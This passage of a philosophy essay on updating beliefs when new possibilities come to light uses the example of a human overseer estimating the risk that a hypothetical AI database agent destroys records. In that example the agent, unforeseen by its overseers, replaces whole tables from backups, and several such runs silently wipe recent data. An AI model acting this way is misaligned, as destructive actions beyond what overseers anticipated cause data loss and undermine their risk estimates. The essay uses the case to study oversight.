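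A defender might answer that you should have worked this out before, since you already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you lacked a step in the reasoning, which you gained by noticing how hard a film's language can be. Whether this reply succeeds depends largely on how broadly one uses the word "unaware". Steele and Stefánsson count absent-mindedness as a kind of unawareness, but they accept that people with other purposes may distinguish more strictly between limited awareness and a plain mistake. The broad sense seems right for an overseer, because a risk estimate that leaves out a route is wrong by the same amount whether nobody could have conceived of the route or everybody forgot it.

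Another defence is that the propositions have changed, so that "an affair" no longer means what it did before you thought of the party. On this view the rule has not failed, because the old proposition no longer exists. But if every discovery replaced the old propositions with new ones, the rule would be useless, because there would be no old odds to carry over.

The cases do not refute everything that Karni and Vierø claimed. In their treatment of new consequences, each new state is incompatible with every old one, and Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible within such limits. But a surprise party is compatible with warm friendship. Overseers have some beliefs about outcomes that are incompatible with the new option and others about outcomes that are compatible with it. Suppose the database overseer also gave even odds on the job finishing by six in the morning, and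 that N always finishes by then. With N at 0.10, the credence in finishing by six becomes 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, and the credence in finishing later is 0.45. Those odds have rightly changed, while a safe pass by the old procedure is still 45 times as probable as a harm by it.

This suggests falling back on a weaker principle, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity. Let T* be the narrowest claim in the new state space that covers everything the old one allowed. For the overseer, T* is "the agent does not use N". The principle requires that, for every old proposition A,

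P+(A | T*) = P(A).

The finishing-times example satisfies the principle, because the odds are still even on nights without N. Bradley had also appealed to this idea in defending the stronger rule. But a refinement adds nothing outside the old possibilities, so T* covers everything and the principle requires every old credence to stay the same. The cinema case counts against that requirement as much as it did against reverse Bayesianism.

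Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether Awareness Rigidity can rationally fail in an expansion. Run 301 suggests that it can. To swap a table, the agent needs permission to replace whole tables. An overseer who had assumed the agent lacked this permission may now think records are less safe even on ordinary nights, when the agent merges in place. In that case, the old credences shift even on the supposition that N is not used.

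Steele and Stefánsson also proposed keeping reverse Bayesianism but restricting it to discoveries that are irrelevant to the comparison in hand. With a single new possibility N, the odds between A and B must stay the same if either

P+(A | N) = P+(B | N) = 0, or P+(A | N) / P+(B | N) = P(A) / P(B).

The restricted rule keeps the old odds between A and B if N excludes both, or if supposing N leaves those odds unchanged. So far, this gives sensible results for the overseer. N excludes both a safe pass and a harm by the old procedure, so the odds between them stay the same. But N makes an early finish certain, so the odds on the finishing time may change.

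### The coin and the shower

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, found a case that the restricted rule gets wrong. Somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so your credence is 0.5 each in heads, tails and a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

If you keep all the old odds, heads and tails both stay at 0.5, because they were equally likely and cover everything. The lion also stays at 0.5, because it was as likely as heads. But tails now consists of the lion and Stonehenge together, which leaves zero for Stonehenge, so you can't believe the new design could turn up even though you have thought of it.

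The restricted rule avoids the zero but gives a stranger result. Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so their odds must stay equal. It doesn't exclude tails, so the odds between heads and tails can change. If you give Stonehenge any credence, say 0.2, heads and the lion get 0.4 each. You now think a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing tails because of what the mint engraved on it. Clearly, heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge's credence should come only from the lion's.

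Mahtani pairs the coin with a second case that makes the rule harder to fix. You are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and give even odds to Bob and the landlord. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. It seems right to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and raise the probability of "a tenant is singing". The two cases have the same form, with the landlord in place of heads, "a tenant" in place of tails and Bob in place of the lion. But the coin case calls for keeping the odds between the broad categories and the shower case for keeping the odds between the narrow ones, so no rule based only on form can handle both.

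Run 301 has this structure if the overseer's labels described only the condition of the data. "Safe pass" and "safe pass by the intended route" then both had a credence of 0.90, because the overseer knew of only one route. Each was 11.25 times as probable as a visible failure. If the overseer tries to keep both ratios, the three broad outcomes stay at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, because they cover everything. The intended route also stays at 0.90, which is all the credence in "safe pass". That leaves zero for another safe pass by N, even though the agent has just made one.

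The overseer has to give up one ratio, and the choice makes a large difference to the risk estimate. N may have been there all along, like Stonehenge on the coins, and some of the 270 safe passes may have been table swaps that nobody noticed. If so, the broad outcomes should keep their credences. Any records that N destroyed are already among the six harms in the log, so the risk estimate stays at 2%. But N may instead be an addition, like the other tenant, because the agent has only just discovered it. If so, the odds among the intended-route outcomes should stay the same, and N adds its own harms. With the same 0.10 and one in five as before, the risk estimate rises to 3.8%. The old credences can't settle which case holds, but old files or creation dates might.

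Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose you learned for certain that there was another tenant. You would hardly be surprised on a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but you would be astonished if you had stayed in the flat many times and knew both men well. Your conscious credences about the singer could be the same in both situations, so something else must explain the difference in surprise, and she thinks it also determines how your credences should change. This explanation fits many overseers. An engineer who knew that the agent could create tables might be unconcerned by N, while a colleague who believed it could only edit rows would be alarmed. The explanation fits less well where nobody had the concepts to form any attitude, and Mahtani does not try to extend it to radically new concepts.

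### Separating the idea from the evidence

Some defenders split the change into two stages. The crudest version gives the new possibility zero credence at the first stage, which satisfies the rule, and raises its credence at the second. Mahtani notes that conditionalisation cannot raise it, since a possibility with zero credence stays at zero. A workable version has to give the new possibility some credence at the first stage.

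In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) proposes that a person whose awareness has grown should first decide which of her new propositions correspond to which old ones, and only then apply the rule about odds. He suggests matching them conservatively, so that earlier reasoning stands unless the discovery disturbs it. With the coin, you could decide that your old reasoning about fairness concerned the two sides and not the engravings, and so keep the old odds between heads and tails. Roussos calls the proposal partial, and people are free under the model to choose how to match old propositions with new ones.

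That freedom is less of a drawback for an overseer than it might seem, because asking whoever designed the form may settle whether "safe pass" meant a method or a condition of the data. The first stage does not obviously help with the cinema example, where the odds shift even though nobody doubts which films are thrillers.

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, offers a rule for cases where a person learns a new distinction and, through it, a new fact. She first extends her old credences to the finer possibilities without changing any of them, and then conditionalises on what she has learned. In one example, a patient has credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 that he has disease A, B or C. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. Suppose he splits C evenly, with 1/8 for each variant. Removing C2 leaves a total of 7/8, and dividing each remaining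 credence by that gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A is still twice as probable as B, but it has gone from twice to four times as probable as C, because the tests ruled out a variant that had half of C's probability.

In general, two old possibilities keep their odds if the evidence contradicts no part of either. If it contradicts part of one and none of the other, the odds can move only against the one it contradicts. A different split of C would have given different results, and the rule does not determine which split to use. Piermont's rule constrains almost nothing when the evidence contradicts part, but not all, of every old possibility. It then requires only that anything with zero credence stays at zero. Piermont accepts this and compares such evidence to a paradigm shift. For expansions like N, he sets the new states aside and applies the same two steps to the remaining credences.

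Steele and Stefánsson had considered a two-stage reply and rejected it as unmotivated, saying that in their cases the second stage would be an odd and spontaneous piece of learning. That seems right for the surprise party and the cinema, where a thought occurs to someone and nothing else happens. But it isn't true of run 301, in which the agent took the route.

To see how much the second stage can matter, suppose a colleague had sketched N on a whiteboard the day before. The overseer would then have had to estimate how likely the agent was to use it. The agent might be unchanged and use N in 0.1% of runs. Or a recent update might have made it improvise, so that it would use N in 12% of runs and also be more careless when it merged in place. These numbers are invented.

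| | Agent unchanged | Agent now improvises |
|---|---|---|
| Credence before run 301 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Chance of N on each run | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Chance of harm in an in-place merge | 0.0186 | 0.05 |
| Credence after run 301 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

At the first stage, this overseer keeps the old odds. Averaged over the two hypotheses, an in-place merge still does harm 2% of the time, and the overseer's credence in N is about 0.007. When the agent then uses N, the overseer conditionalises on that. Its credence that the agent improvises rises from 0.05 to 0.86, and its credence in N on the next run rises to about 0.10. The chance of harm in an in-place merge also rises, from 2% to 4.5%. If N does harm one time in five, the total risk of harm on that run is 6.1%. Keeping the old odds with the same credence in N would have given 3.9%.

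So there is a reason for the second stage when the AI has demonstrated the option, and that stage changes the odds that the first stage preserved. The odds would have stayed the same if improvising were unrelated to careless merging. Reverse Bayesianism is then a rule for cases where an overseer has an idea but no evidence, and even there it can fail, as in the cinema case.

The calculation also needs credences the overseer never had. Nobody had listed N before the run, so the overseer makes up the 0.05 afterwards, knowing what the agent did. If it had been 0.005, the credence in N after the run would have been less than half as large. Karni, Vierø and their co-author suggest that an experimenter could separate the stages by eliciting a person's odds straight after a discovery and again after a delay. On run 301 the discovery and the demonstration came together, so there were no earlier odds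 to elicit. The overseer has to reconstruct them, which is the third position's whole method.

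## Second position: reserve probability for the unforeseen in advance

On run 301 the database overseer had no credence to give N, having already divided all of it among the three listed outcomes. The second position is to reserve some credence before anything surprising happens, by adding a line to the form, "something not on this list", and giving it a probability. Philosophers call this placeholder a catch-all.

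Suppose the overseer had reserved 0.05. The listed outcomes then share the other 0.95 in their old proportions, which gives 0.855 for a safe pass, 0.076 for a visible failure and 0.019 for a harm by the documented procedure. The risk estimate also depends on how often unforeseen events destroy records. If one in five does,

risk = 0.019 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.029,

and the overseer reports 2.9% instead of 2%. The one-in-five figure matters as much as the size of the reserve. If unforeseen events did harm only one time in fifty, like the listed ones, the estimate would stay at 2%. If half of them did harm, it would be 4.4%.

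When N appears, it takes its credence from the reserve. The division in the last column is only an example.

| Outcome | No reserve | Reserve of 0.05 | After N joins the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe pass | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Visible failure | 0.08 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Harm by the documented procedure | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| N | none | none | 0.03 |
| Something not on the list | none | 0.05 | 0.02 |

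The listed outcomes keep their odds, as under reverse Bayesianism, but they also keep their credences, because the overseer reserved probability beforehand. With this reserve, learning of N only from a colleague's whiteboard sketch could raise the overseer's credence in N to 0.05 at most. Raising it to 0.10, the figure in the earlier examples, requires evidence about how often the agent uses N, such as run 301.

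### Why a list might always need a remainder

The philosopher Abner Shimony brought the catch-all into Bayesian thinking about science in 1970, to stay open to theories that nobody has proposed yet. In 1992 John Earman described how scientists would "shave off" part of the catch-all's probability for each new theory and leave the probabilities of the old theories unchanged. But Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability, and Earman doubted that shaving off could describe a scientific revolution.

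De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the catch-all needs no special justification. Orthodox Bayesians hold that credences are probabilities, that people should update by conditionalisation, and that the space of possibilities covers everything that could be the case. On that view, anyone who has a credence in a claim must also have one in its negation. De Canson imagines someone with a wrapped book who has thought of novels and poetry but has never heard of short stories. Since the book could be something else, "neither a novel nor poems" is also a possibility, and the person needs a credence in it whether or not they ever learn what else a book could be.

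When this person hears of short stories, "neither" divides into "short stories" and "something else". "Poems" would also divide if they learned that some poems are in prose. De Canson concludes that all awareness growth is refinement, meaning that people become able to draw distinctions within a space of possibilities that was complete from the start. If she is right, N was always among the overseer's possibilities, as an unnoticed part of the negation of the three labels. Ordinary probability theory then still applies after run 301, although it doesn't determine how much of the catch-all's probability N should receive.

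The difficult case is someone who is convinced that the list is complete, as the original overseer seems to be, since their three credences added up to 1. De Canson replies that such a person has mistaken a claim that could be false for one that must be true. Orthodox Bayesianism already has trouble with people who make logical mistakes, so awareness growth adds no new problem. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an overseer who has already made the mistake and reserved no probability.

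Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, gives a more practical argument for a reserve. If your credences in the listed hypotheses add up to 1, you should accept a bet in which you lose everything you own if none of them is true and win nothing otherwise. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, answers that the offer would make you think of the missing possibility, and you could then turn down the bet. So the argument shows only that you need a catch-all once someone has raised the question of whether the list is complete. That is nearly enough for an overseer, because a manager raises that question by asking whether 2% is the whole risk.

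Romanovskiy also denies that a credence of 1 in the list has to mean certainty. It can mark a working assumption for one investigation, which the investigator will drop if a possibility outside the list turns up. This seems a good description of how people use forms with three boxes. The practice becomes dangerous when a report gives the number without the assumption, because a reader who sees a 2% risk can't tell that it means 2% if the list is complete.

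### Can anyone grasp "everything else"?

Several philosophers object that nobody can assign a sensible credence to a claim with no content. As de Canson explains their reasoning, you don't know what the catch-all contains, so you can't tell how it relates to your evidence and therefore have no basis for giving it a probability.

De Canson rejects the second step. If the friend who gave you the book loves experimental literature, you have good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems, even if you can't name a third kind. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have collapsed may reasonably expect today's theories to collapse too. She also doubts that content distinguishes a catch-all from other claims. A layperson who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry, quantum gravity or something else understands the first two no better than the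 third.

Romanovskiy grants that such grounds sometimes exist but denies that they always do. Researchers know a great deal about syphilis and still disagree about whether it reached Europe from the Americas. They can learn little from the fate of past theories of matter about whether they have overlooked a third explanation of where syphilis came from. They might refuse every bet on the catch-all and say they have no idea. De Canson would reply that people often have no idea about ordinary hypotheses either, and nobody proposes excluding those from probability theory.

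The overseer is better placed here than the historian of syphilis, because the agent runs every night and the overseer can learn how often runs fall outside the list. The historian has no similar series of cases for judging a theory of where the disease came from. The objection is therefore weaker against the size of the reserve, which the fourth position tries to estimate from data, than against the guess that one unforeseen event in five does harm.

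Steele and Stefánsson raise a different objection. A catch-all that covers every other way the world might be contains everything in some universal set except the listed possibilities. They doubt that a person could have that set in mind, since by assumption she can't express some of its members, and the idea of such a set may not even be coherent. They also see no reason to attribute a catch-all to someone who doesn't suspect she has missed anything. They do accept a subjective catch-all, which stands for possibilities that a person thinks she may have left out and might later be able to describe. People often use these, as when a cyclist deciding whether to drive to work considers "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies.

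The subjective version is enough for practical purposes. "The run ended in a way that none of our three labels describes" is vague about what would happen, but two reviewers with the logs could usually agree on whether it had happened. This version doesn't require a view on every way the world might be, but somebody has to suspect a gap beforehand. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that such suspicion is reasonable when an action is unprecedented, or when the situation is at least as complex as others in which one's list has proved too short.

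They illustrate the effect on decisions with a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might prefer to go ahead in every scenario she can describe and still decide against it, because she thinks the ones she can't describe are likely enough and bad enough. The database overseer could face the same reversal on a smaller scale. If company policy forbade unattended runs above a risk of 2.5%, the overseer could allow them based on the list alone, but not after adding the reserve.

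### What evidence does to the reserve

To update the reserve by conditionalisation, the overseer also needs a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if something unlisted has happened. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought estimating this likelihood was hopeless, because the catch-all includes every hypothesis that nobody has thought of.

The probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is false can sometimes be measured. Romanovskiy discusses a pregnancy test, where the only alternative to "Mary is pregnant" is "Mary is not pregnant". If she is not pregnant, the probability of a positive result is the test's false-positive rate, which the manufacturer can measure. But nobody can look up how probable a given particle decay would be if some unknown theory replaced the Standard Model of particle physics.

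The overseer's evidence is often of the second kind. Suppose a quick check finds the right number of records in the database. An unlisted event might pass this check as often as the listed outcomes do, or only a tenth as often. With a reserve of 0.05, the odds of an unlisted event to a listed one start at 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds.

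| Likelihood ratio, unlisted to listed | Credence in an unlisted event after the check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 |

The same reassuring check either leaves the reserve untouched or removes nine-tenths of it, and the overseer has no obvious way to choose between these results. One suggestion, which Strevens mentions and quickly dismisses, is to give the catch-all the average likelihood of the listed hypotheses. If the overseer weights that average by credence, the ratio is always 1, which simplifies the arithmetic but means that no check could change the reserve.

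A better response is to look for checks whose likelihoods don't depend on the details of the unlisted route. Nearly any route that replaces the table will change its creation date, so an unchanged date is strong evidence against unlisted routes that replace the table. A correct record count rules out much less. Such checks reduce the problem but don't remove it, because some unlisted routes won't touch the table at all.

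### A reserve without a number

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, accept that the catch-all has no definite prior or likelihood and work out how much a Bayesian can do without them. Their example is a food inspector who tests dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five dishes she tests are positive. The probability of that result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen, and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one.

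If she began with equal credences, she should now think the kitchen is 3.2 million times as likely to be careless as careful. But both explanations made the result very unlikely, which prompts her to consider a third, that her test strips might be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive. She takes this hypothesis out of the catch-all and gives it the same prior as the other two. Because it gives the result a probability of 1, contamination is now 1/0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

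Wenmackers and Romeijn call this open-minded Bayesianism and describe two versions. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior and likelihood appear in the formulas as symbols without values. In the "silent" version, the inspector leaves the catch-all out and makes every statement conditional on one of her explicit hypotheses being true. Either way, she can compare her explicit hypotheses, because the unknown terms cancel, but she can't say how probable any of them is.

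Romanovskiy considers this the best available treatment of the catch-all and thinks the missing numbers are no great loss, since scientists mostly choose between rival theories. But an overseer isn't choosing between theories. If τ is the reserve and h is the share of unforeseen events that do harm, then

risk = 0.02 × (1 − τ) + h × τ.

Without values for τ and h, this could be anything between 0 and 1. The overseer could still say that a safe pass is 45 times as probable as a harm by the documented procedure, but couldn't say whether the agent meets a 2.5% limit. Open-minded Bayesianism suits an overseer diagnosing what went wrong, but not one who has to certify a system.

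It has another weakness. Under standard conditions, as evidence accumulates, a Bayesian whose list includes the true hypothesis will come to make the same predictions as that hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme loses this guarantee and offers a version that restores a form of it. The danger is that people can keep adding new hypotheses tailored to the data they already have. "The strips are contaminated" explains five positive results perfectly, but so would many other stories the inspector might invent after seeing them.

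### A reserve that can grow

Earman objected that each new theory takes a share of the catch-all's probability, so later ones start with less and less, until a newcomer has no real chance. But a theory can overcome a small starting probability. If the inspector had thought contaminated strips only a hundredth as probable as a careless kitchen, five positive tests would still have made them about 31 times as probable as the careless kitchen. The problem is more serious for estimates of risk. After several surprises, an overseer who only ever subtracts from the reserve will report that hardly anything remains to be discovered, although the surprises suggest the opposite.

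Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, avoid this by letting the reserve change size. They add a consequence, "none of the above", to their theory of acts and consequences. With two acts and two known consequences, the 2014 working version gives the same nine states as the earlier example about leaked details, except that "none of the above" replaces the leak. The overseer can fully describe four of these states but only partly describe the other five.

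Karni and Vierø derive two constraints on how beliefs change after a discovery. The fully described states keep their odds relative to one another, and so do the partly described ones if the overseer counts each together with everything it has split into. But the theory doesn't determine how the total probability divides between the two groups, so a discovery can leave a person feeling less ignorant, more ignorant or neither. Explorers who mapped a new coast had less of the Earth left to find, while the discovery of the structure of DNA raised questions that biologists hadn't known to ask.

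Like the discovery of DNA, N could suggest that more discoveries remain. An agent that rebuilds tables from backups may have other tricks, so the overseer might give N a probability of 0.03 and raise the remaining reserve to 0.08, leaving 0.89 for the three old outcomes. If each unforeseen event, including N, has a one in five chance of being harmful, the risk estimate rises from 2.9% to about 4%. The theory permits this change but doesn't require it. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) extends the framework to long time horizons, in which a person can expect to make many discoveries.

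The model also allows different reserves for different acts. A captain bound for India in the 1490s might be sure that on the route around Africa he will either reach India or sink, but allow that sailing west could end in some third way. An overseer might reserve very little for staff who follow a written procedure and much more for an agent with broad permissions. "None of the above" also has a utility, which Karni and Vierø read as the excitement or fear that the unknown arouses. Steele and Stefánsson think it can also reflect a belief based on evidence, as when a policy-maker expects the unforeseen effects of a new technology to be bad because such effects have often been bad before. The overseer's one-in-five figure is, or should be, based on evidence in the same way.

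### Expecting one's own estimate to change

If the overseer can foresee that discoveries like N will push the estimate up to 4%, it seems odd to report 2.9% today. Steele and Stefánsson develop this thought into a principle they call Awareness Reflection. Suppose you predict that the only way you will change between now and some later time is by becoming more aware. Then your credence in any claim now should equal the credence you expect to have in it later. Your later self will be as rational and well informed as you are, and will have thought of more, so you have no reason to disagree with her.

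The derivation takes two steps. Let P₁, P₂ and so on be the credences you might end up with. If you trust your more aware self, then on the supposition that she will have the credences P₁, you should adopt her view of any claim A:

P(A | my later credences are P₁) = P₁(A).

The same holds for P₂ and the rest. By the law of total probability, your credence in A now is the average of your credences in A under each supposition, weighted by how probable the supposition is. Putting the later credences into that average gives

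P(A) = P(my later credences are P₁) × P₁(A) + P(my later credences are P₂) × P₂(A) + …

Suppose the overseer has hired outside testers to look for unlisted routes, and thinks the estimate is equally likely to end at 2% or 6%. The estimate should now be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 6% = 4%. Reporting 2% until the testers find something would ignore the equally likely 6%. The same averaging applies to ordinary evidence, because someone who plans to conditionalise can't expect her credence to move in a particular direction. So the overseer doesn't need to know in advance whether the testers will bring ideas, evidence or both.

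The principle allows the old odds to change. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone planning a trip to the beach who has a credence of 0.4 in sun, 0.4 in cloud and 0.2 in some weather she hasn't thought of. She expects that when she identifies the third possibility, she will move either to 0.6 for sun and 0.2 for cloud or to the reverse, and she considers both equally likely. Her expected future credences in sun and cloud are still 0.4 each, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection. Yet she is certain that the odds between sun and cloud will change from 1:1 to 3:1 in favor of one or the other.

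### The Dutch book argument

Steele and Stefánsson support the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose the overseer reports 5%, although the later estimates of 2% and 6% remain equally likely. The excess arises because, even on the supposition that the later estimate will be 2%, the overseer puts the risk at 4%. (On the supposition that it will be 6%, the overseer agrees with it, and the average of 4% and 6% is 5%.) A bookmaker sells the overseer three tickets concerning some later run, say run 400:

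- Ticket 1 pays £10,000 if the estimate falls to 2% and run 400 then destroys records. The overseer thinks this has a probability of 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, so £200 is a fair price.
- Ticket 2 pays £400 if the estimate rises to 6%. A fair price is £200.
- Ticket 3 pays £200 if the estimate falls to 2%. A fair price is £100.

The overseer has now spent £500. If the estimate rises to 6%, only ticket 2 pays, and the overseer has lost £100. If it falls to 2%, ticket 3 pays £200, and the bookmaker offers the overseer another £200 for a promise to pay £10,000 if run 400 destroys records. The overseer accepts, because this too is a fair price at a 2% risk. The promise and ticket 1 cancel out whatever happens on run 400, so the overseer has spent £500, received £400 and again lost £100.

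Overseers don't usually place bets, but the argument uses money only to expose the inconsistency. A more serious limit is that it assumes the later estimate deserves trust. Steele and Stefánsson exclude cases in which something other than awareness changes the person, such as a drug or an experience that transforms her outlook. Commercial pressure would also count as such a change. An overseer who expects to report 2% because management wants the agent running by Christmas has no reason to adopt that figure now.

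The argument also needs definite credences about one's own later credences. If the overseer has no view on whether the estimate will end at 2% or 6%, the bookmaker can't price the tickets. Steele and Stefánsson then fall back on a weaker principle, which requires only that your credence in a claim, on the supposition that you will later have a certain credence in it, be no higher than that later credence. A critic might also object that nobody can predict the effect of an idea she hasn't had. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she need only predict its effect on claims she already understands. The overseer already understands the claim "Run 400 destroys records", even if she can't foresee how the agent might do it.

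Within these limits, overseers can use the principle to check their own record. If every round of testing has raised the estimate, and the overseer expects the next round to raise it again, the present estimate is too low. If an overseer's estimates are sound, surprises will sometimes lower them.

It also offers another way to set the reserve. An overseer who expects the estimate to end at 4% on average, and who thinks that one unforeseen event in five does harm, can solve 0.02 × (1 − τ) + 0.2 × τ = 0.04 to get a τ of about 0.11, more than twice the 0.05 in the earlier example. The result depends on the accuracy of the forecast, but people may find it easier to say how far their past estimates have moved than to put a probability on "everything else". An overseer who never made such a forecast, and who first thinks of a reserve after run 301, can only ask what reserve would have been reasonable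 beforehand.

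## Third position: rebuild the prior and reassess all the evidence

An overseer who had no credence in N, and no reserve of credence to assign to it, can set the old credences aside, form a new prior over the longer list, and reassess all 300 runs. On this view the old credences have no special standing, because they only summarised the same runs under three headings.

### Re-reading the logs

Suppose the logs include each table's creation date, which N resets. Nobody had a reason to look at these dates before, but they show that 30 of the 270 safe passes used N. Staff had ticked "safe pass" because the job was done and the number of records was right. The overseer then compares those 30 tables with other backups and finds that in 6 of them the agent had worked from an out-of-date copy and wiped out recent changes.

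| Original label | Merged in place | Used N, data intact | Used N, data damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe pass (270) | 240 | 24 | 6 |
| Visible failure (24) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm (6) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Harm therefore occurred in 12 of 300 runs, or 4.0%, twice the old estimate. This is the raw frequency, and a prior would shift it a little. One simple prior adds one imaginary run of each of the five kinds in the table. Two of those kinds are harmful, so the estimate becomes 14 in 305, or 4.6%.

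Keeping the old odds gave a risk estimate of 3.8% with the same share and harm rate for N. The estimates differ because that rule takes N's 10% proportionally from all three old outcomes, whereas in the logs all of it comes from the safe passes. Using the logs therefore lowers the odds of a safe pass to a harm, both by the documented procedure, from 45:1 to 40:1. But the choice of rule changes the risk estimate by only 0.2 percentage points. If N caused harm half the time instead of a fifth of the time, the estimate would rise by three percentage points under either rule.

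So N's share and harm rate matter much more here than the choice between the two rules. Re-reading the logs provides both numbers, which the first position has to get from somewhere else. It also shows when the agent used N. If all 30 uses came in the last 60 runs, the agent now uses N about half the time, and the risk on the next run is about 11%. The harm rate is still uncertain because it comes from only 30 runs, 6 of them harmful. A standard 95% interval for that rate is 8% to 39%, which by itself puts the overall risk between 2.8% and 5.9%.

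### Why there may be no general rule

Under conditionalisation, people hold fixed whatever the new evidence doesn't directly affect. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this rule has no clear meaning when awareness grows, because no boundary separates the credences that the growth affects from the rest. In their model, a new proposition changes the set of possibilities behind every old claim. N might bear on how safe the in-place merge is, how much a record count proves, or how far to trust the staff's labels. The form of those beliefs doesn't determine which of them should change.

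Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the prospects for a general conservative rule are bleak. They don't prove this, since they examine only two candidates closely, reverse Bayesianism and Awareness Rigidity. But the coin and shower cases had the same form and needed opposite treatment, so it is hard to see what a better candidate would look like. They also ask why people should want to be conservative at all once they have found that their earlier state of mind was flawed, and an overseer who has just discovered six harms among the safe passes might well ask the same.

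The overseer may be able to keep some old credences. Steele and Stefánsson expect awareness growth to have small effects in many cases, and where supposing N makes no difference to an old comparison, its odds can stay the same. The third position goes further than they do. It follows most easily from the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational set of credences. On that view, old credences never constrain new ones, even after ordinary learning. Anyone who rejects that view needs a reason to think that the old credences no longer constrain the new ones.

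### Six arguments for conditionalisation

Pettigrew looks for that reason in the arguments for conditionalisation. He takes six of them and works out what each would require of someone who gains an idea instead of evidence. The arguments come in three pairs, each with one argument based on the payoffs of the choices that credences lead to and one based on the accuracy of credences, meaning how close they are to 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods.

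In 1976 Peter Brown compared plans for changing your credences, where a plan specifies new credences for each thing you might learn. In any state of the world you would learn some fact, adopt the credences the plan specifies and choose whatever then looked best, so the plan has a definite payoff in that state. Brown averaged these payoffs using your prior. He showed that a plan to conditionalise does at least as well as any other, whatever decision you face, and that every other plan does worse for some decision. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved a parallel result for accuracy.

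Neither argument carries over to new ideas. You can't plan for a particular idea without already having it, though Pettigrew thinks treating plans as dispositions avoids this problem. A worse problem is that the payoffs can't be averaged. The overseer's three original states didn't specify whether anyone would think of N, so a plan for responding to N has no definite payoff in any of them. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer one response over another, a result Pettigrew calls Anything Goes.

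One possible repair is to average using credences that extend the old ones to cover new ideas. The best plan is then always to leave every old credence unchanged, a norm called Conservatism. But this assumes that the new credences should be judged by the old ones, which is the question at issue.

The second pair of arguments concerns how present and future credences fit together. In Pettigrew's version of an argument by David Lewis, your present credences must be a weighted average of the credences your plan might lead you to. If they aren't, you will accept bets now and later that together lose money whatever happens. In the accuracy version, by R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew, if you violate the same requirement, some other combination of earlier and later credences would be more accurate whatever happens. Conditionalisation follows if you must also become certain of what you learn.

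This requirement, the Weak Reflection Principle, does apply to new ideas. It resembles Awareness Reflection, except that the weights can be anything, rather than your credences about what you will later think. Pettigrew finds it too weak. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You might plan to raise "right" to 7/12 if you learn to tell socialists from communists, and to raise "left" to 7/12 if you learn to tell social from fiscal conservatives. Neither change makes sense, but they balance, so the principle permits both. An overseer could similarly jump from 2% to 50% on hearing of N, as long as some other discovery would have lowered the estimate to 1%. The overseer can always construct a balancing response afterwards, so the principle rules out no actual change.

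Dmitri Gallow's 2019 argument does not use plans. When you learn something, you stop caring how accurate your credences are in the states it rules out. Gallow therefore gives every set of credences a score of zero in those states and uses your old credences to calculate expected accuracy. Conditionalisation produces the credences with the highest expected accuracy. The betting version of the argument replaces accuracy with payoffs.

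A new idea doesn't rule out any states, so in a refinement the old credences still have the highest expected accuracy, and by this argument you must keep them all. Pettigrew finds this too strong. Suppose you know nothing about Jan and give 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. Then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, as you would have done if you had known about both kinds from the start, and this raises "liberal" to 1/2. The example depends on having no evidence except the number of labels. An overseer with 300 runs on file shouldn't think harm more likely just because the form now lists two kinds of it. In an expansion, the old states no longer cover every possibility, so you can't calculate expected accuracy, and the argument again allows any new credences.

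Pettigrew responds that even the strongest of these arguments applies only while you still judge things by your old credences. If several priors were reasonable, yours had authority for you only because you held it, and a new idea can make you give it up. This typically happens when you realise that if you had thought of the possibility at the outset, you would have started with a different prior and reached different conclusions from the same evidence. You may then set a new prior over the longer list of possibilities and update it on everything you know. Usually, this unsettles only related beliefs. For example, learning that Jan might be a leftist unsettles your beliefs about her politics, but not about how many white rhinos are left.

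He adds a betting argument, much like Strevens's, against keeping the old credences unchanged after an expansion. With those credences, the database overseer would pay £90, £8 and £2 for three tickets that together return £100 if any listed outcome occurs and nothing if the agent uses N.

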